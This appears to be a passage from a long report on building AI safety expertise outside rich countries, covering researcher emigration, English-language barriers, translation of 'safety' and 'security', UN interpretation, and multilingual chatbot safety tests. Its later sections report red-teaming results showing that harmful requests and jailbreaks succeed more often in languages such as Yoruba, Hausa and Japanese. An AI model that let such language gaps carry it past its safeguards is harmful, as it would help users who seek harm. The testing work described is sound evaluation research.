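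This seems to be happening in Latin America, where the oldest AI safety groups date only from 2022 and no university has a laboratory devoted to technical AI safety. The region's training mostly "feeds people outward", according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*. The paper names five researchers from Brazil, Argentina and Peru, including Araújo, who work for institutions in the North.

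The size of the loss is unknown. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. That figure covers elite researchers from all countries, including France, and isn't limited to safety, so it gives little idea of how many people leave Brazil or Kenya after a course in AI safety. Okolo and Raji also cite 2021 research that found AI hubs emerging in Bangalore, Johannesburg, São Paulo and Lagos. These hubs give engineers more reason to stay, though not necessarily to work on safety.

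Leaving may well be the right choice for the individual. A reader who had studied the options for people starting out in Chile commented that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, the UK or the EU, even though many people wanted to work locally. Emigrants can still mentor people remotely or advise new groups, but they can't easily take a post in a Chilean ministry or supervise students in Santiago.

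### Should field-building expand to new countries?

Araújo was an organiser but also gave several reasons for caution. One was that the most talented people would find opportunities abroad anyway, so a local programme would add little. This is in tension with the worry about emigration, because training doesn't cause the loss of someone who would have left anyway, though it may change what that person works on.

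The argument also assumes that established programmes are good at finding talent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives reasons to doubt this. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, reviewers have little time for each application, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Many promising people must therefore miss out by chance. The few who would win a place anywhere may not need a local programme, but those just below them and people who can't move abroad could gain a lot from one.

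BASE goes further, arguing that funders are unlikely to pick many of its researchers because of geographic distance, and that most would otherwise help make AI more powerful. Its evidence at the time was more than 400 expressions of interest in its fellowship. That shows strong demand, but not how good the applicants were or what they would have done instead.

Araújo also worried that weak early efforts could damage the field's reputation. An official who has a bad first meeting with an amateur group may turn to one of the many other groups that want to talk about AI. However, the harm Araújo had seen in Brazil, India and Mexico came mainly from scandals abroad rather than poor local work. Foreign funding creates a similar problem today. US donors pay for nearly every safety programme in Latin America, so some local institutions are wary of looking like part of someone else's campaign.

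Bergal accepts that field-building can misrepresent ideas, put off potential allies and give influence to the wrong people, but believes the benefits have been much larger. Bergal, whose job is to fund such work, doesn't give detailed evidence for this view. Araújo responded to these risks by starting with a small course, getting criticism from experienced people early and leaving government officials until later. This limits the damage from mistakes, although Araújo conceded that waiting could mean missing the peak of public interest.

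Araújo's most serious worry was that training might send people into AI development instead of safety. Araújo had met people who left LMICs for safety fellowships and ended up helping companies build more capable systems. The figures from MATS are more reassuring. About 80% of its graduates now work in AI safety or security. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, three graduates said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful, and one of them described a mixture of safety work and model training. But MATS is unusually selective, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that other programmes may keep fewer of their graduates in the field. An open course in a city with many technology jobs and no safety jobs could keep far fewer than MATS does.

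A common reply is that safety gains more from each new person because it is a much smaller field. If 10,000 people develop AI and 1,000 work on safety, training another 1,000 people, half of whom go into each field, lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument holds only if the ratio is what matters. For someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, 500 more developers do harm, unless most of them would have gone into AI development anyway.

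Another reason for caution by 2026 was that the field may already be training more beginners than it can use. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the estimated full-time workforce of the whole field in 2025. Employers mainly lack senior researchers who can supervise others. One commenter on Bergal's article guessed that half of those who start now will never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied, arguing that very little of the field's impact comes from research and that newcomers can use AI systems to fill gaps in their knowledge.

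The shortage of places for beginners is an argument against more entry-level research training anywhere, including in Berkeley, but a weaker one against training people for governance work in their own countries. If citizenship rules and the need for local knowledge keep a Brazilian out of a job in Washington, similar barriers will usually keep an American out of the equivalent job in Brasília. A course in Brazil could therefore help fill that job even when California has a surplus of research fellows, provided that the Brazilian government creates and funds the post.

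## Language in courses and meetings

Someone who wants to work on AI governance needs English at almost every step. A law graduate in Cochabamba, Bolivia, who reads English fairly well but rarely speaks it, has a harder time even finding a course, since most courses advertise in English and a search in Spanish may turn up mainly cybersecurity classes. The application asks for short essays, and a reviewer with a few minutes for each can easily mistake clumsy English for unclear thinking. The course itself has readings and a weekly video call, where the others may have moved on by the time the graduate has put a sentence together. Later, journals expect papers in English and employers hold interviews in it.

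The losses multiply across these six steps, so if language stopped a fifth of otherwise suitable people at each one, only about a quarter would get through them all. Nobody knows the real proportion for AI safety, because most of the research on these losses covers other sciences.

### The cost of working in a second language

The most detailed figures come from *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. It compared native English speakers with people from countries where English proficiency is moderate (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) or low (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal). The figures below for reading, writing and rejection are for researchers who had published only one paper in English.

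| | Native speakers | Moderate-English countries | Low-English countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a first draft | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 94% | 38% |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often have to improve the English when revising | 3% | 43% | 43% |

If the same ratios held for a course with three hours of reading a week, the Bolivian graduate would need about 4.4 hours and someone in Nepal about 5.7. Over eight weeks, that is roughly 11 extra hours for the graduate and 22 for the person in Nepal. Course readings are usually easier than research papers, so the real difference may be smaller.

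In the rows on writing and talks, people from the countries with weaker English oddly report less extra work. Something besides skill in English must affect these answers, perhaps how polished people expect their own work to be.

Speaking English seems to deter people more than reading it does. Among early-career researchers from Japan and Spain, about 30% often or always skip conferences in English because of the language, and about half avoid giving talks. Both countries are rich, so travel costs are unlikely to be the main reason. More than 65% of early-career researchers from the countries with weaker English often or always struggle to explain their work confidently at conferences.

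Help with English also depends on money. Japanese researchers tend to pay professional editors, while most from Bangladesh and Nepal neither pay for editing nor ask a colleague to check their English.

The survey probably understates how many people English keeps out, since it covers only researchers who had already published a paper in English. But its figures for writing are likely to be too high by now, because it came out in July 2023, before most researchers had got used to chatbots that correct their English for almost nothing. Chatbots help much less in a live discussion or a job interview.

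Some evidence comes from software engineering, a field closer to AI. In *Motivations and Barriers to Communicating Software Engineering Research* (2026), 9 of the 18 early-career researchers interviewed described language as a barrier, and one said that weak English limits how much people join in discussions. The interviews show that the problem exists in computing, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

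English also affects who looks productive. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey to model how many papers researchers publish. Its estimates imply that, at an average career length, researchers from the countries with weaker English have about a third fewer papers in English than native speakers of the same gender, discipline and national income level. When papers in all languages were counted, the estimated difference disappeared, and researchers from lower-middle-income countries had about 17% more papers than those from rich countries. A selection panel that counts only English papers would miss much of these applicants' work.

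*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examined peer reviews in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found biased comments about 40 times as often for papers on languages other than English as for papers on English alone. Of 73 examples of negative bias, 62% were demands to show that the results hold more widely. Such a request can be fair, but a researcher who works on Amharic gets it far more often than one who works on English. Other reviewers asked why a paper dealt only with Sanskrit, or suggested adding English. The study concerns the language a paper is about, so it doesn't show whether reviewers also mark down authors whose own English is weak.

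### One word for safety and security

Some of the field's basic terms don't translate cleanly, which limits how much translating the material can help. In English, AI safety usually means that a system doesn't cause harm through its own faults or behaviour, and AI security means that it withstands people who try to attack, steal or misuse it. The two overlap, but English has a separate word for each. Spanish has one everyday word for both (*seguridad*), as do Portuguese (*segurança*) and Chinese (*ānquán*).

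Spanish uses "seguridad" for both "safety" and "security", so a literal translation can lose the distinction between them. If a government announces in English, "The institute will work on AI safety, and the defence ministry will handle AI security," a literal Spanish version reads, "El instituto trabajará en la seguridad de la IA, y el Ministerio de Defensa se encargará de la seguridad de la IA," which gives both bodies the same job.

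A careful translator would notice this but would have to make a policy choice. Changing the second term to *ciberseguridad* (cybersecurity) makes the sentence clear but narrows the ministry's task to preventing hacking and the theft of data or models. If the original also meant stopping terrorists from using a chatbot to plan an attack, the translation omits that task. If the translator leaves *seguridad* on its own, many readers will think of policing.

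Literal translations of official texts and names can lose the distinction between "safe" and "secure". The UN's *FAQ* lists "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of the four themes of its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. The literal Spanish translation is "IA segura, segura y confiable". A translator can drop the repeated word and lose one of the three qualities, or write *protegida* (protected), which sounds less natural. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a stronger focus on crime and national security, but the two names are the same in a literal Spanish or Chinese translation.

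Chinese and Spanish each use one word for both "safety" and "security", which may have affected the figures on the regional gap. This could help explain why the Beijing-based *Global Index for AI Safety* counted data security papers as safety research and an Argentine unit linked to cybercrime as a safety institution. The compilers may also simply have preferred a broad definition.

Spanish uses *seguridad* for both safety and security, and other fields distinguish the two by adding an adjective. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, writes *seguridad tecnológica* for nuclear safety and *seguridad física* for nuclear security. AI courses could do something similar, or put the English word in brackets, as long as translators agree on one version and keep to it.

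### What happened when Claude translated an essay into 17 languages

A small trial in 2025 showed that machine translation of AI safety texts had become cheap but was hard to check. A Dutch speaker had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, translate *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), into 17 languages. The trial cost about $45, less than $3 per language.

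Claude wrote a program that split the essay into chapters. Claude made a glossary of important terms for each language, explained its choices and translated the chapters, which the program then rejoined. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reviewed the results.

Some terms were translated badly. The essay redefines AGI as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the initials still spell AGI in French. In Polish, "generality" starts with an O, so the letters became A-O-I. Claude translated "alignment", the field's word for making an AI system's goals match what people want, with a Polish word for levelling or equalising. Polish speakers in the effective altruism movement had already debated how to translate the term and settled on a word closer to "adapting". Claude had that word in its glossary as a second choice but never used it. The Russian version had a similar problem, and the Danish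 one switched repeatedly between a Danish term and the English one.

The person running the trial could judge the Dutch version and read a little Spanish. Friends found the Polish, French and Greek versions understandable but stiff. The Polish reader noticed that a phrase about closing the gates *to* AGI had become closing them *for* AGI, which garbles the essay's main demand. Human checks were reported for four languages, all European, and not for the other 13.

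GPT-4o's reviews did little to separate good translations from bad ones, because it criticised something in every translation and then said it was mostly fine. Several translations also reached the output limit and broke off early, because some languages need more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Anyone could spot this by comparing the endings, but only someone who reads Korean could find an error in meaning in the middle of a Korean chapter.

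The choice of languages reflected the chip industry, military spending and membership of the UN Security Council. Spanish, French, Arabic and Malay are useful in parts of the Global South, but the list had no Portuguese, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

Much stronger models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4, so a new Spanish or French version would probably read better. There is less reason for confidence about low-resource languages. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, cites SAHARA, a 2025 benchmark that covers 517 African languages and 16 kinds of task. Models did far better in English than in most of these languages, including Hausa, Wolof, Oromo and Kinyarwanda, each of which has millions of speakers. SAHARA tests more than translation and predates the newest models, so it can't show how well they would translate a course into Hausa.

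Translation also costs more in these languages. Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, describes a "token tax" that arises because the same content takes more tokens in many low-resource languages and companies usually charge by the token. At the prices in the 2025 trial, though, translation would still cost little even if it were several times more expensive.

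The expensive part of translation is finding someone who knows both the language and the subject. Such people are scarcest in the languages that models handle worst, so bad translations are most likely where there are fewest people to catch them. A course organiser with a few hours of a specialist's time should probably use them to produce a glossary of about 50 terms, because later translations can reuse it and an error in a key term spreads through the whole text.

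### Interpretation at UN meetings

Governments have the same problem in international talks, although the UN has formal rules on language. It has six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The UN General Assembly's *Pattern of conferences* reaffirmed a 1987 request that the Secretary-General treat all six equally.

*Global Goals, Local Realities* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that informal consultations and negotiations at the UN often have no translation services. Diplomats do much of their drafting in these meetings, so a delegate from Senegal may negotiate the wording in English before hearing the final debate in French. By Rahimi-Midani's count, nearly three billion people don't speak, read or write any of the UN's six official languages. Restoring interpretation in those languages would help the Senegalese delegate but not a community group that works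 only in Bengali.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that helped to run the Global Dialogue, pays for interpretation only at a fixed list of meetings. According to ITU's *Implementation of Resolution 154 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022) and Resolution 1372* (2025), its spending on interpretation fell from 2.7 million Swiss francs in 2019 to 1.2 million in 2024. In 2024 it translated about 1,400 pages into English and between 7,800 and 9,000 into each of the other five languages, so most of these documents must have been written in English. ITU issued that report, written for its working group on the six languages, only in English.

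In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments that the UN was close to financial collapse. *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility*, an article in the trade publication Slator, reports that the UN has since cut sign-language interpreting and live captions and limited spoken interpretation and document translation. Losing captions also hurts delegates who read English better than they understand it when spoken.

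Most current proposals rely on AI. In September 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on multilingualism that encourages the Secretary-General to use machine translation under human oversight. Andorra's delegate stressed that the resolution would cost nothing extra, according to the transcript in the UN's *General Assembly* records. A separate UN-wide plan, which ITU helped write, aims to introduce AI interpretation in at least 10% of meetings if member states approve, or in meetings that would otherwise have no interpretation. ITU has also asked governments to nominate local interpreters who could work remotely, which would save travel costs and keep human interpreters doing the work.

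The best public test of AI interpretation so far gave poor results. For the *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), language staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) took 18 speeches from its 2024 assembly, three in each of its six official languages, and used a commercial product to interpret each speech into the other five. They graded the content of the 90 interpretations sentence by sentence. The average score was 46%, and only one reached the pass mark of 75%.

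Some of the mistakes could have caused diplomatic trouble. Greece became "Chris", and when Spain's delegate spoke of terrorist attacks by Hamas, the system's Arabic transcript named the United States instead. A less obvious error may matter more in policy talks. A speaker said that maternal deaths had fallen *by* about 70%, but the French and Russian versions had them falling *to* about 70%, which a listener would have no reason to doubt.

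WHO chose speeches with difficult features such as strong accents and many figures, and it didn't give human interpreters the same test. The product may well have improved since. By January 2026, *External facing* (2026), WHO's guidance, allowed AI interpretation in meetings with outsiders if WHO's language staff had tested and approved the tool. It also warned that nobody can review simultaneous interpretation before listeners hear it.

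ITU came to a similar view in late 2025. It was considering AI interpretation for informal meetings without interpreters, but early feedback suggested that the quality was too low for formal meetings with negotiations and subtle wording. This division is awkward because informal UN consultations are often negotiations too. Still, for a delegate who would otherwise understand very little, unreliable AI interpretation is probably better than none, provided everyone checks the agreed wording in writing afterwards.

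Some groups have tried to get language onto the agenda of AI talks. UN DESA's *Mind your language* describes how La Francophonie, which links 93 states and governments through the use of French, campaigned for linguistic diversity in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. The compact led to the Global Dialogue, whose official themes include the linguistic effects of AI.

Before the 2026 Dialogue, two US groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative, made a joint submission on linguistic diversity. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* summarises its proposals: open models and datasets for particular languages, a bigger role for local language experts, shared tools for testing AI in many languages, and more money for regional research networks. Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, suggests that governments use their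 bargaining power, for example by giving AI companies access to national archives only if they improve their models in local languages. These ideas could make AI systems work better in languages such as Wolof or Quechua, and so eventually make AI interpretation more useful, but they would not provide interpreters for next year's meetings.

### Discussion, mentoring and feedback

Even a perfect translation of a course would cover only its written part. Cohort courses also depend on weekly discussion, where participants test their understanding by explaining an argument and hearing objections. If the facilitator speaks only English, someone who has read everything in Spanish knows the ideas but lacks the English vocabulary to discuss them, and may be less prepared for the call than someone who struggled through the English text.

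Mentoring is even harder to translate. Chatbots now translate written comments on a draft well for most purposes. But mentors also give advice in passing, such as which question isn't worth pursuing or who is about to hire, and a hesitant speaker gets less of it. Amano and colleagues found that non-native speakers who had lived longer in English-speaking countries published more papers in English. Better English is one likely reason, though the team notes that access to collaborators could be another.

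Participants also need to keep reading after the course ends. About 98% of scientific publications are in English, according to *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (Ramírez-Castañeda, 2020), a study of Colombian biologists. AI changes so quickly that a translated reading list goes out of date within months.

Running everything in the local language avoids some of these problems. A Spanish-language cohort of the course AI Safety Collab and a hackathon in Mexico have both done this. This approach requires facilitators who know the subject and speak the language, and foreign employers tend to hire such people away.

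How much English a course should include depends on what its participants want to do next. Someone who hopes to join a research fellowship in Berkeley will eventually need to argue in English, and an all-Spanish course only postpones that. A graduate in Cochabamba who wants to draft Bolivia's AI law will have to explain *seguridad* to legislators in Spanish, which a course taught in English doesn't let them practise.

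## Language in AI safety testing

Language also affects how safely AI systems behave. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and then test whether they do. Most of that training and testing is in English, so a model that does well in English tests may behave less safely when users write in Hausa or Telugu.

### Why good behaviour in English may not carry over

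The simplest reason models can misjudge requests in low-resource languages is that they have little text in those languages to learn from. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 7,000 languages are spoken and that around 1,500 have easily available data. A model that has seen little Wolof may not recognise a harmful request in Wolof, or may mistake a harmless one for a threat.

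Safety training also tends to favour English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

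Safety tests in other languages are often translated from English, so they cover only the harms that the original writers thought of. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia is an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western culture (yellow on the outside, white on the inside). Suppose a school in Malaysia wants to know whether a chatbot will help pupils bully each other. A translated test would include insults from English, but probably not "banana". The chatbot could pass the test and still write the insult when a pupil asked for it.

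Translation can also remove the harm from a prompt. In a joint test by several governments, an English prompt contained a request to forge handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which made the request much more innocent. A model that refused in English and helped in Malay would look less safe in Malay, even though it had received a different request.

Peppin and colleagues, who mostly work for the AI company Cohere and its research lab, expect these problems to reinforce themselves. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and use models to grade other models' answers. Both methods work best in languages that models already handle well. The alternative is to pay or persuade fluent speakers to write and check examples, which is slow and can be disrupted by events unrelated to AI. In Cohere's Aya project, which recruited volunteers around the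 world, power cuts ended some video calls early, and a group of 35 Burmese speakers stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

They mainly recommend funding tests written in each language as well as translated ones, getting developers to publish how their models perform in each language, and giving researchers in poorer regions more computing power. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it would benefit from more attention to the subject. Julia Kreutzer of Cohere's lab also worked on the review by Yong and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

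### What safety researchers study

For their review, Yong and colleagues searched the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology, for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300 and discarded the 28% that were about something else, leaving a little over 200.

Papers that studied only English outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. These figures imply that at most about 30% of the papers over the five years covered any language other than English. Mandarin Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Most other languages appeared mainly in papers that compared many at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Such a paper can show that a model does badly in Afrikaans but has little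 room to explain why.

About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) do not name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages does. Readers can easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

The review would miss a paper on hate speech in Hindi that never uses the word "safety", as well as any work in journals or at regional conferences. But the team chose these conferences because they probably cover more languages than the other big AI conferences, so the imbalance may well be worse elsewhere.

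Studies that cover many languages can still hide a bad result if they report only an average. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. Yong and colleagues want researchers to report the lowest-scoring language alongside the average, which would be easy and would have shown the Bengali result.

### Measurements from 2026

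Tests published in 2026 still show serious problems in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten of these languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu, with nearly 2,000 prompts in each. A language model wrote short scenarios set in particular countries, and three people from each country checked whether they were realistic. The same model then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario, so a chatbot couldn't do well just by refusing everything on a sensitive subject.

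Models scored below 60% on appropriate safety behaviour, as measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Specialised filters, which developers use to screen requests and answers, were worse at recognising harm than general-purpose models. Further training on the new data improved results considerably, and some small filters then performed nearly as well as models up to 30 times their size.

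AfriGuard's prompts are machine translations from English that native speakers corrected. Abdullahi and colleagues' *UbuntuGuard* (2026) instead started from questions written by 155 experts in fields such as healthcare. It found that English-centred tests overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

Many of the failures in AfriGuard were confused replies that happened not to help the user. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and two native speakers per language scored every answer. Rejection rates reached 69% in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba. The models' poor understanding of Yoruba limited the number of harmful answers they gave in that language. Aya 101, a Cohere model built to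 cover 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts.

A model that is safe in Yoruba because it can't understand the question will probably become less safe as its Yoruba improves, unless its refusals improve too. GPT-4o Mini may be an example, since harmful requests succeeded 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English. All six models tested date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the study is a poor guide to the best current models.

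Faruna's *LSR* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a slightly newer model. The model refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about two million speakers. Each language had only 14 prompts, so a single answer moves the score by about seven percentage points. The order of the four African languages could therefore be due to chance, although the overall gap from English is probably real.

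The choice of model also matters a lot. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in European languages. In the languages with less data, harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time against Mistral-Nemo but only 1% against GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. The rate was about 18% for two versions of Llama 3.1, although one was almost nine times larger than the other. So weak safeguards in languages with less data aren't inevitable, and making a model bigger won't necessarily fix them.

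Models can also fail users by refusing harmless questions, but results on this measure are much better. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of them in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 across all nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. These refusal rates don't measure whether the answers were correct.

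### A joint test in ten languages

Governments have started to test for these gaps together. In the months before February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

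The institutes took 699 English prompts from three existing benchmarks, one each from MLCommons (an industry body), Japan's National Institute of Informatics and Meta. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Institute staff translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, though some languages had only part of the set. Singapore then used the prompts to test two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades and overruled those they disagreed with.

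On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable and 74% of the other's, but the report doesn't specify which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. The gaps were smaller than in the African studies, perhaps because far more text is available in most of the ten languages.

The averages hide larger differences. Jailbreaks worked on one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little data. In French the overall gap was only about one point. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

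Some of the answers counted as acceptable were useless. One of the two models answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, and both sometimes produced text unrelated to the question. Annotators often had to mark such answers as harmless. The Telugu team suggested that a model that hasn't been properly tested in a language should usually say that it doesn't understand, which these models hardly ever did.

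The institutes also wanted to know whether an automated grader could replace human annotators. The table shows the share of answers that the grader and the annotators classified differently.

| Language | Whose institute checked the answers | Disagreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% |
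| French | France | 8.3% |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less |

The most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Japan's annotators rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers to the MLCommons prompts. The grader had accepted 40 of those 81, so a developer who relied on it would have missed about half the bad answers. The grader never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted.

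Japan's high figure may partly reflect stricter annotators. The human verdicts were not very reliable in general. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes reversed an earlier decision. Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator. Annotators could also see the grader's verdict before giving their own, which probably swayed some of them and made the grader look more reliable than it was. The reported results come from a single run in each language. With two models and so few annotators, the exercise is better evidence about how to run such tests than about how safe models are in any language.

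### Who belongs to the network

The US commerce secretary launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It first met that November in San Francisco, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* made joint testing one of its four priorities and set the aim of sharing the benefits of AI with countries at all stages of development.

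Kenya is the only LMIC and the only African country among the ten members. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the first meeting, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported. The joint test credits a "Kenya AISI", although *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found no AI safety institute in Africa in 2025.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that Britain will coordinate the group. The new name omits "safety", as does the new name of Britain's institute.

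The membership had not grown by July 2026, when AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members. The list did not include Germany or Italy, which CSIS had described as potential members, or India, although it has its own institute.

### Does contributing a language bring influence?

In the ten-language test, Kenya's team checked the Kiswahili answers, but the questions came from benchmarks that others had written. Japan influenced the content much more because it supplied a benchmark as well as a language. As a result, some of the privacy questions in Telugu were about people in Yokohama and pupils at Japanese schools.

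Testing can also include a language without involving the country where most of its speakers live. Canada's institute handled Telugu and Farsi, and no Indian or Iranian body was involved. It also handled Cantonese, and judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested what it was meant to test.

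Kenya might have chosen different risks for the joint test. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies, and found that they most often mentioned disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Kenya's strategy also raises data colonialism and the power of big platforms. The joint test covered privacy and crime but had no category for election disinformation, even though altered audio clips had helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election.

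Tests of a chatbot's answers can cover election disinformation, but they cannot measure job losses or the power of platforms. Anyanwu and colleagues included 100 prompts on political manipulation in Nigeria, and a Kenyan team could write similar prompts in Kiswahili.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's next joint test, which covered AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, out of 156 in each language (about 6%). The network had already chosen the category, but Kenya had a larger role than in the earlier test. The institutes also added Hindi and, after feedback from the previous round, hid the graders' verdicts from the annotators.

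The agents did badly in every language. One acted safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%, and results in English were only slightly better than in the other languages. Two automated graders disagreed with people far more often than before, by 15% to 41% depending on the grader and the language. The graders were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

This gives Kenya some bargaining power. If graders can't judge Kiswahili, the network needs people who can, and Kenya could offer them in return for a bigger say over the questions. However, Canada has already shown that an institute can find speakers of other countries' languages at home, which weakens Kenya's position.

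Kenya's influence is harder to see in the network's guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the network's first best-practice guide, builds mainly on a document from NIST, the US standards agency. It does advise testers to check automated scores against human judgement on a sample of answers, which fits the language tests' findings. But it leaves out tests of safeguards and refusals, the main subject of the ten-language exercise, though the network may cover them later. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the three papers that accompanied the guide. NIST (2026) had said that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

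African researchers have had more control over tests they helped to build. Many of the people who built AfriGuard belong to Masakhane, a community that works on African languages. The team consulted two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa and drew on an African policy framework before choosing the test's ten categories of harm. AI companies can ignore the test, but a ministry in Nairobi or Abuja buying a chatbot for public services could ask each bidder for its score.

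## Courses and policies written for other countries

A lawyer in Lagos could finish a good course on AI governance and still be unprepared to advise a first client, such as a public hospital that wants to buy an imported system for deciding which patients a doctor sees first. The course might cover the EU's AI Act, the powers of US agencies and the safety policies of the leading AI companies, but the hospital would want to know whether anyone has tried the system on Nigerian patients, what the contract can require the seller to disclose, and which regulator will handle complaints.

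In much of Africa that regulator is probably a data protection authority. Okolo and Raji report that about 38 of the continent's 55 countries have data protection laws with rules on automated processing, but consider these laws too narrow to regulate AI on their own. A course centred on EU and US policy may leave them out entirely.

Foreign law can still help, because a lawyer can ask a seller that also trades in Europe for the documents that EU rules require. But someone who advises buyers of imported AI systems needs to know much more about contracts, testing and local regulators than about how companies in San Francisco should train their models.

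### How one policy course divides its time

*Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, by Kambar, Rafael A and the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS, 2025), describes a course for people who have already taken an introductory one. It has eight core weekly sessions, three optional ones and a final project of about three weeks.

One of the eight core sessions compares AI policy around the world. Two others cover governance more generally, through lessons from history and international coordination. Four are about dangers: loss of control over AI, disinformation and cyberattacks, damage to political systems, and war. The other is an introduction. None of the 11 titles mentions a particular country, imported systems or how governments buy AI.

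Each session has two to four hours of reading. If the comparative week divided that time equally between the United States, the EU, China, Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia, each would get 20 to 40 minutes. That is enough to read a summary of the African Union's AI strategy, but not the strategy itself, which is about 60 pages long.

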